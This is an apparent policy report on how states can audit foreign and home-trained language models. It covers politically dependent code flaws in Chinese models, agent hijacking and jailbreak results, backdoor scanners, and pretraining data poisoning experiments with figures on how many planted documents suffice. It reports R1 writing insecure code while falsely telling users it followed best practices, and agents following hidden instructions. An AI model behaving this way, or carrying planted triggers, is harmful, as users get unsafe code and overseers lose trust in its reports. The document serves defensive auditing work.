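CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Combining the 121 versions with the 50 tasks gave 6,050 prompts. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the team sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 per model. They ran DeepSeek's full model, with 671 billion weights, from its public files, so no filter in the company's app could affect the results.

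Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human checked 85 of the answers and found that in 91 per cent of them the grader had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable.

Severe flaws appeared in 19 per cent of R1's answers when no customer was named and in 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The rise of 8.2 percentage points is 43 per cent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Anyone who sees only the rounded figure could easily think that half the code was unsafe.

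CrowdStrike tested each version of the system prompt 250 times, so the 27.2 per cent for Tibet means 68 seriously flawed answers, compared with about 48 for the plain version. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly 3 comparisons out of 100, and CrowdStrike made about 120. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is more convincing. Chance would not favour politically sensitive additions over others, such as an American retailer, yet the additions that made the code significantly worse included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

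When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the program. The code was not valid, yet R1 told the user that it followed PayPal's best practices. When the request didn't mention the Tibetan customer, R1 wrote a sound program. In a follow-up test, the team asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community, and R1 left the administrators' page open to any visitor. The flaws were much milder when the website was for a football fan club.

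R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. It often drafted a detailed plan before declining in its final answer. The researchers ran the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. The association could then have spread to unrelated work such as programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this. The company sells security products and would benefit from a more alarming account, which makes its innocent explanation easier to believe.

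Distillation passed on these biases, and apparently R1's censorship too. A version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers showed nearly the same pattern in its code, often in a more extreme form.

### Repeats with newer models

In May 2026 the American defence contractor Booz Allen ran a similar experiment on four newer Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130 per cent worse for vulnerabilities when the customer was a US government agency. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 worsened much less, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change. Kimi did, however, refuse politically sensitive work, citing Chinese law in English.

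As a control, the testers paired requests about China with nearly identical ones about Russia, such as asking for a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and another to detect Russian ones. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that the Chinese models fulfilled the requests about Russia but refused those about China. A general reluctance to help the American military therefore can't explain the refusals.

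The figures on code quality are less solid. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 versions of the system prompt, each combination would have fewer than eight scored answers. Booz Allen also sells AI testing and wants the US government to ban Chinese models from its own systems.

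In October 2026 the AI security company Hirundo reported a smaller effect in Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, found that an app for an American defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than the same app for a Chinese one. Retraining the model to remove its alignment with the Communist Party eliminated the difference, but asking for secure code did not. This supports CrowdStrike's idea that political training causes the bad code, though Hirundo sells this kind of retraining. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the volunteer-run site anoni.net, found no independent replication by 1 November and no reply from Alibaba's Qwen team.

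These three studies point in the same direction, and I would not dismiss them because their sponsors have something to sell.

They agree, so a real effect is likely in at least some Chinese models, but its size is uncertain. The Kimi result also shows that a heavily censored Chinese model can still write equally good code for American customers.

### What the government testers measured

In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a job. For instance, an agent sorting email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the user's passwords. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average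 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

The same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8 per cent. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. These gaps are large, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

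The newest DeepSeek test covers V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) tested the model on cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI published no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so the test does not show whether DeepSeek has fixed the security problems found in 2025.

That evaluation also shows why states need their own tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some private. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

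In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of attack. For the first, the model had to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports an average of 76 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

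The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attempts, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten.

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Kimi's overall rating is based only on the 41 browser flaws. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in, so a defended ministry would be harder to attack.

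The July results were also soon out of date, and the gap they showed was not a lasting safety margin. By September an American developer had reported that the newest open-weight model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee.

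### Four findings that are easy to confuse

These results involve different problems, and a ministry would deal with each one differently, but headlines often describe all the results as evidence that Chinese models are "unsafe".

| Finding | What testers observe | Public evidence | What a ministry can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Refusals or official Chinese positions on certain subjects | Strong for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi | Ask the same sensitive questions in its own languages, and use another model for political subjects |
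| Weak resistance to misuse | Obedience to harmful requests or hidden instructions | Strong for DeepSeek's 2025 models; Kimi K3 attempted attacks when asked | Add filters and limit what the model can open, send or run |
| Careless code | More security flaws, sometimes depending on the customer | Moderate for DeepSeek and Qwen; Booz Allen found no such change in Kimi K2.5 | Review and test the code before using it |
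| Planted backdoor | Hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained into the model | None for DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi | Check the weights, and limit the damage that a bad answer could do |

The public studies do not show that anyone planted a backdoor in these models. Booz Allen says it saw no backdoors in the code the models wrote and has no proof that the flaws were intentional. This does not rule out a backdoor in a model's weights, because a model with one could write code that contains only ordinary mistakes. Officials may know more than the public does, since the House report has a classified annex.

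An unintended flaw in a model can look the same from outside as a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* describes models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned a certain year. DeepSeek's R1 wrote more flawed code when a prompt mentioned a certain place, but tests of its answers cannot show whether its developer intended this.

The small size of the effect suggests an accident. A saboteur would presumably want more than 8 extra flawed programs in every 100, and would not want code so broken that it fails to run. But a cautious saboteur might choose a small effect because it looks accidental. The harm to the Tibetan power company is similar either way, but the intention matters to a government deciding whether to trust the developer's next model.

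### Why more questions cannot settle it

CrowdStrike found its effect because it guessed where to look, and the company acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. A planted trigger could be something unrelated to Chinese politics, such as a misspelled product name, a date, or a string of characters that no honest user would type.

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three. There are 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences, so a ministry that tested a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. A five-token trigger would take ten billion times as long. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which might be a subtle flaw in a long program.

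Triggers can also depend on meaning instead of exact words. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model that slanted its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a position on policy. A tester who tried only programming tasks from government users and policy questions from ordinary users would have missed the slant.

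A large test shows how a model responds to the kinds of request included in the test, but it shows almost nothing about inputs that an attacker chose because nobody would test them.

### Searching the weights

A state that has downloaded a model can look inside it for traces of a backdoor. On 4 February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner that does this, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Models memorise some of their training data, including the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of what it has memorised. It then tests suspicious phrases from those fragments for two further signs. One is unusual attention, meaning that the model's internal calculations concentrate on the phrase and largely ignore the rest of the prompt. The other is a sharp change in the model's output when the phrase is present.

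An auditor can use the scanner without the training data and without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. But the scanner requires the model's weights and tokenizer, so a ministry could not use it on a closed model accessed through an API, as AI News points out. It also cannot repair a model, so if it finds a backdoor, the main remedy is to discard the model.

Microsoft's backdoor scanner works on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, according to The Biggish's *Microsoft scanner detects LLM backdoors via three behavioral signals, low false positives*. The Qwen-based version of Singapore's SEA-LION has 27 billion, nearly twice the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 is about 48 times as large as a 14-billion-weight model, and Kimi K3 is 200 times as large. The method may work on bigger models, but a good result on a small model is not enough to certify them.

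Haselhorst and colleagues, at the University of Bonn, found another limit when they tried the scanner on a model they had backdoored themselves. The model showed only weak evidence of having memorised the examples used to create the backdoor. In their alternative method, the auditor takes a second model that they believe to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect model behaves in normal use without learning the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a larger set of prompts and looks for those on which their internal activity differs most.

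In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. An auditor would not know about this trigger, but even a mild prompt about Hogwarts made the suspect model and the one it was compared with diverge, which would give the auditor a subject to investigate.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed. They scored each ranking by how well the relevant groups filled the top ten places, where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores about 0.01 to 0.02. Across eight planted backdoors, the simpler version of their method scored between 0.30 and 0.80. It also picked out censored political subjects in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These results are impressive because the method was given no information about what to find.

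A national auditor should still be careful with this method. The researchers specified by hand a few groups of prompts near the triggers, and a real auditor might have none. The method also only ranks prompts, so someone has to decide whether the top ones indicate sabotage or just a subject on which two models normally differ. And it needs a clean model to start from, which is awkward for a state that does not fully trust any foreign developer.

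Other work explains how backdoors operate once researchers know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. The team could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from the models' internal activity. The features that detected the phrase did not always control the switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped it. This could help a state disable a backdoor it had already found, but finding one is harder.

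Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model contains a backdoor, and its scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. An alarm would raise the chance to about 48 per cent, and a scan that found nothing would lower it to about 1 in 1,000. These rates are invented, and the main difficulty is that researchers measure such rates on backdoors they planted themselves, whereas a foreign intelligence service that had read their papers would try to build one that the scanner misses.

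### What an audit team needs

The computing for behavioural tests can be cheap. If each of CrowdStrike's 30,250 answers ran to 3,000 tokens, generating them at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens would cost about $316. A ministry testing its own copy of the weights would pay more, because it would need to rent or own the chips. CAISI, for example, ran V4 Pro on high-end NVIDIA chips in the cloud. Scanning the weights of a very large model requires similar machines, as well as engineers who know how to record the model's internal activity.

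Paying staff costs more than generating the answers. If a national team had one specialist check 5 per cent of 30,250 answers, at 15 minutes each, the work would take nearly ten weeks. The team would also need security experts to write realistic tasks, engineers to run the models and statisticians to separate small effects from chance. It would have to repeat much of this work for every new version.

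Access is harder to get. CAISI and its British counterpart could test American models with the safeguards off because the developers cooperated. Even Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The two institutes ran only a limited set of tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, so any state with enough chips can now test its own copy.

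Most of the published tests also use the wrong languages for a mid-sized state. Booz Allen tested prompts in English and Mandarin but based its findings on the English ones. A Ukrainian auditor would need to know whether the model writes worse code when asked in Ukrainian to write it for a Ukrainian ministry, and whether naming an army unit changes its answers. A translated test will miss some of this. Native speakers who know which names and phrases are politically sensitive in their country have to write the prompts and judge the replies.

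The launch budgets of national institutes give a rough idea of the cost. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute in 2023. Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its own institute in 2024, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one that year. The figures cover different periods and none is a current budget, but they suggest that a mid-sized state can afford a modest institute. The British institute has a long head start, having tested frontier models since November 2023, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

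### Sharing the work between states

Smaller institutes can divide the work. They first agree on the exact model file, the prompts, the number of repeats and the grading rules, because changing any of these can change the score. Each institute then runs the tests in its own languages, has native speakers check a sample of the answers, and shares the results. In a joint exercise led by Singapore in 2025, testers from several governments asked two open-weight models safety questions in ten languages. Their group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since published a list of key practices and open questions, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

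Pooling audits works especially well for open weights, because every member can download the same file and compare its hash. If Singapore finds that a Qwen model behaves oddly in Malay, Ukraine can rerun the test instead of taking the result on trust. Woodward and Rogoyski include pooled regional capability in their proposed strategy. Auditing seems an easier place to start than training, since the partners do not have to agree on who owns a model.

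States will want to keep some tests private, partly because tests lose their value if developers obtain the questions and train on them. Each additional partner raises that risk. A defence ministry would also hesitate to tell a dozen governments which code names it had tested as possible triggers, but it could share its method and general results.

### The thinner record on American open weights

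Nearly all the public research is aimed at finding faults in Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and to look for security weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and nine months later he signed the letter that cut off foreign users of Claude.

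A mid-sized state is right to be wary of this imbalance. CAISI's 2025 comparison did include gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and CrowdStrike compared R1 with two open Western models. But the only American model Booz Allen tested was closed, so its experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's nationality from the effect of its being closed. None of these tests names Gemma or Nemotron, the American model families that Ukraine and Singapore have built on, and the lack of reported problems with them partly reflects how little they have been tested.

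In Booz Allen's tests, Claude's vulnerability score fell by 18 per cent when the customer was a US federal agency. Booz Allen presents this as a point in Claude's favour, and for an American agency it is. But it also means that the American model's code changed with the customer's identity, and a broader search might find more such changes. Booz Allen did not test what Claude writes for a ministry in Kyiv or Singapore.

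DeepSeek's results are still poor. The hijacking and jailbreak gaps were too large to be explained by political bias in the choice of targets, and the same tests were run on the American models. The imbalance is a reason to test Gemma as thoroughly as Qwen. Ukraine could adapt CrowdStrike's test by replacing the references to Tibet and Falun Gong with Ukrainian ministries, American agencies and Washington's rivals, and running the same 50 tasks on both models.

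## The 250-document experiment: poisoned data in home-trained models

A state that trusts neither Gemma nor Qwen can train its own model, but it cannot keep foreign text out, because no government owns the trillions of words that pretraining requires. Most of them come from the public web, usually through Common Crawl or a shared dataset filtered from it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Anyone who can publish a web page, or comment on someone else's, can try to get text into Common Crawl.

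In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text designed to teach a model something and waits for developers to collect it. During pretraining, the model learns to predict every document, including the planted ones. If a rare phrase appears only in planted documents, and the same kind of text always follows it, the phrase becomes a trigger that leads the model to produce that kind of text.

### Seventy-two poisoned models

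Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, that meant planting 15 billion, so the threat to large models looked remote. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

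The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random points in the data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of size, amount of text and number of planted documents, or 72 models in total.

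Each planted document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens, which were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how improbable the tokens in its continuations were. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly broken text. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

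The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The number of planted documents, rather than their share of the dataset, predicted whether the attack worked.

### From 260 billion tokens to 15 trillion

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totalled 420,000 tokens, about as much text as three or four novels. That was 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. In a national training run of 15 trillion tokens, the same text would make up 0.0000028 per cent, or one token in about 36 million.

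Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough in a run of 15 trillion tokens, which is 58 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment trained on. The run would also use more text relative to the model's size. Most national models have fewer than 70 billion weights, and even a model that large would train on more than 200 tokens per weight, while no model in the experiment trained on more than about 40. The result held so steadily over a twentyfold range of model sizes that the required number probably rises slowly, if at all. A security planner should assume that hundreds or thousands of documents might be enough, but that is a guess based on much smaller models.

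The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was also harmless. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for more dangerous behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The team also put its documents directly into the datasets, whereas a real attacker has to get them through crawling and filtering. Anthropic thinks getting documents included was always the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

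### Does later training remove the poison?

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the kind of fine-tuning that developers do before releasing a model. They also planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. This backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

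Other experiments have produced conflicting results. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study that poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data in four ways. Three of the effects (gibberish, false beliefs and prompt leaks) measurably outlasted later training. The fourth, which made the model answer harmful requests, did not persist as strongly.

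The most worrying result comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command in 92.7 per cent of test cases containing the trigger, and the smallest did so in 13.1 per cent. The attack counts as successful in a test case if any one of 32 attempts works, which is reasonable for an agent that would meet the same trigger many times.

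The trigger in those tests was ordinary text that might already be on the target's computer. When the trigger was an artificial phrase instead, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5 per cent. Some effect remained when planted text made up only 0.0005 per cent of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250-document experiment. Hu and colleagues therefore answer part of the objection that experiments had shown only harmless behaviour, although their largest model was smaller than most national ones.

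*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training left Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which was planted during pretraining, almost unchanged. The earlier planting may explain the difference, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

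A large dataset does protect against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this loss grew with the share of training text that was corrupted. An attacker who wants to degrade a whole national model would therefore need far more text than one who wants to plant a hidden trigger.

### Past the crawler and the filters

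*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted in comments under web pages would reach a finished dataset. The researchers simulated the comments on stored copies of pages instead of posting on real sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent, the share of all pages from which a planted comment would reach the dataset.

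That is about twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, a large open training set. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 comments in the final data would need to reach roughly 190,000 pages. One person couldn't do that by hand, but a state or a spam business could.

The two studies are less comparable than this suggests. The simulated comments averaged about 37 words, so 250 of them would contain only around 3 per cent as much text as the 250 documents in the 2025 experiment. Graf and colleagues did test how such text affects models, by trying to make small models prefer one company to a rival. The models developed the preference, but fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent.

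Larger models kept more of the poisoned behaviour in Hu and colleagues' study but less in this one. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning can correct a preference because it shows up in ordinary answers, while a backdoor stays hidden during fine-tuning unless the trigger happens to appear. Nobody has tested the two side by side.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison training data is Russian. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. The sites, now usually called the Pravda network, published over 3.6 million articles that year. Investigators concluded that the articles seemed to be meant more for AI developers' crawlers than for human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the technical report on a European multilingual model. The report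 also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

That figure does not show that the network had poisoned anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false claim may come from a page the chatbot has just found rather than from the model's weights. Removing the page from the search results would remove that source, but it would not remove a claim the model had learned in pretraining. A ministry that runs its own model without web search faces only the problem of false claims learned in pretraining.

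Newer studies of chatbots disagree about how common the problem is. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they asked too few questions.

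The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites for disinformation risk, got a much higher figure by asking only about subjects that mainstream media had not covered. One question was whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, which only Russian state-aligned sites had claimed. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claims in about 70 per cent of their answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20 per cent.

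Both results can be right, because Russian propaganda has little effect on a chatbot's answers about well-reported events but a large effect when the chatbot can find nothing else on the subject. GDI's questions show how badly a chatbot can do, while the larger study gives a better idea of what most users see.

No study seems to have counted Pravda articles in a major training set or shown that they changed a model's weights. The evidence on Chinese state media is much better. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24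 per cent.

They then continued pretraining the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, when asked in Chinese, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original did almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text also pushed the model in that direction, but less. Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning without the intent, since the state wrote the articles for its own citizens. If propaganda can shift a model by accident, a government that tried to do so would have a good chance of succeeding, which makes the lack of evidence about the Pravda network less comforting.

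### Why a small language may be easier to poison

If only the number of planted documents matters, a hidden trigger should take about as many in Lao as in English. A political slant is different, because the planted articles compete with everything else in the training data on the subject. Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese text, which may be why 6,400 articles affected it so much. Suppose a language has only 20,000 web pages about its country's government. Another 6,400 from a hostile neighbour would make up 24 per cent of the total, while in English they would be a tiny share of millions of pages.

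The filters are weaker too. Graf and colleagues tested filters designed for English. The quality filter alone removed just over half of the planted comments that reached it, so a team without a good equivalent in its own language would let through about twice as many. Filtering can fail badly in less common languages. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites an audit of a 119-language dataset built from Common Crawl, in which more than 10 per cent of the material in 11 of the languages was pornographic. A team that misses that much pornography is unlikely to notice a few hundred slanted news stories.

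Machine translation makes it easy to publish the same story in thirty languages. It also produces so many clumsy but legitimate pages that awkward grammar is no longer a reason to suspect a page. Developers who are short of text sometimes translate English datasets, including any false claims in them. Researchers don't know how much this adds to the risk because they have mostly studied English and Chinese.

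Fewer people are also likely to notice poisoned documents in a national-language dataset. Thousands of researchers examine the popular English datasets, but a national team may have only a handful of engineers who read the language well, and those engineers have to finish the model too.

Small languages do not always do worse, as one recent study shows. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga put 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election to four AI services and collected 18,263 answers. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that 34.6 per cent of the answers in Russian cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4 per cent in Latvian. These figures measure what the services cited rather than what their models had learned, but they suggest that hostile states had put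 less effort into Latvian or that Latvian outlets covered the election well.

Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. Commercial models praised the government more in the languages of countries with little press freedom. Where the press was free, answers in the national language differed little from those in English. A free press therefore gives a country some protection, but where the press is not free, a national model may repeat the government's propaganda.

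### What a national team can do, and what it costs

A team can start by choosing its sources. TildeOpen's developers removed websites that the European Union has sanctioned, including the Pravda network, and said they knew of no earlier model whose makers had done this. Blocking known sites is easy, but it misses copies. Only 12 per cent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. Planted comments also appear on respectable sites that nobody would think of blocking. When GDI applied a blocklist of 191 sites to Claude's web searches, the sites almost vanished from the results, but the number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly differed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other pages carried the same stories.

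A list of approved sources would be much safer than a list of banned ones. For example, an outsider would find it hard to plant poisoned text in the court registries that Ukraine is using. But such collections are far too small to pretrain a large model, so most teams have to add web text.

The team should also keep a frozen copy of everything it trains on. Some shared datasets are only lists of web addresses, and a page can change after one person checks it and before another downloads it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have exploited this to alter 0.01 per cent of a well-known image dataset for about $60. A stored copy with a published hash prevents such changes, though it also preserves any poison already in the data. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens would need about 60 terabytes of storage, which costs very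 little compared with the training run.

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents. This catches an attacker who posts the same page a thousand times, but not one who posts the same comment under a thousand different articles, because each page as a whole is unique. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived. Stricter matching of passages would catch more, but it would also delete legal formulas, prayers and quotations that a national model ought to know.

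Quality filters have the same drawback. A team training on English text can throw away half its data and still have plenty, but a team training on Lao text cannot. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of planted false claims intact. Rewriting trillions of tokens also takes a lot of computing, and the rewriting model is probably foreign.

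Reading random samples is very unlikely to find a few hundred planted documents. If a 15-trillion-token collection contains 15 billion documents and 250 of them are planted, a team that reads 10,000 at random has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing any. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a better tool, a search index that covers a whole training set. With an index, a team can find every document containing a phrase within seconds, but only if it already suspects that phrase.

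Checking each dataset separately can also miss poisoned examples whose effect appears only when they are mixed with clean ones. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tests. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, much as before, so an inspector who tested the dataset this way would have passed it. When the team mixed the examples with four times as many clean ones, the rate rose to 16 per cent on prompts that contained the trigger, because the clean examples had taught the model to connect the bad behaviour with the trigger.

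Tests after training are still worth doing, but ordinary benchmarks won't reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored 58.5 per cent on general ability, and the clean model of the same size scored 58.3. Searching the finished weights is harder, for the reasons that apply to DeepSeek and Kimi. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage overall, because the attacker must plant the documents first and the defender can examine both the data and the model afterwards. That is true for a team with time, staff and a complete copy of the data, but a small national laboratory rushing to meet a launch date may have none of these.

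### The same web on all three routes

Choosing a foreign model does not avoid this risk, since foreign developers collect the same web pages. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed them correctly 3 to nearly 10 per cent of the time, so their training data probably included state media articles. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test and reports that newer models complete the phrases substantially more often.

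A large vendor can afford better filters than a ministry, but a ministry that licenses the model has to take their quality on trust.

A state that adapts an open-weight model inherits whatever data the base model's developer collected, then adds its own. In fine-tuning too, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Many teams download instruction datasets and partly trained models from public sites, and Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned versions of either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Flaws in a popular base model also spread widely. If an outsider had planted a backdoor in Llama, it could reach 14 national projects.

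An attacker interested in one country can target its home-trained model by concentrating on that country's language and websites. But the state can inspect the model's training data. If officials report that a strange phrase makes the model misbehave, engineers can search the frozen data, find the documents and work out who published them. With most foreign models, they could only report the phrase to the developer. Switzerland's Apertus is an exception because its training data is public.

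After finding the poisoned documents, engineers would still have to delete them and repeat at least part of the pretraining. Laboratories save copies of a model during training. A copy saved 40 per cent of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of 250 scattered documents, too few for the attack to work in the 2025 experiment. For a model that took as much computing as Llama 3 70B, repeating the remaining 60 per cent would take about 3.8 million GPU hours, or $11.5 million at $3 an hour.

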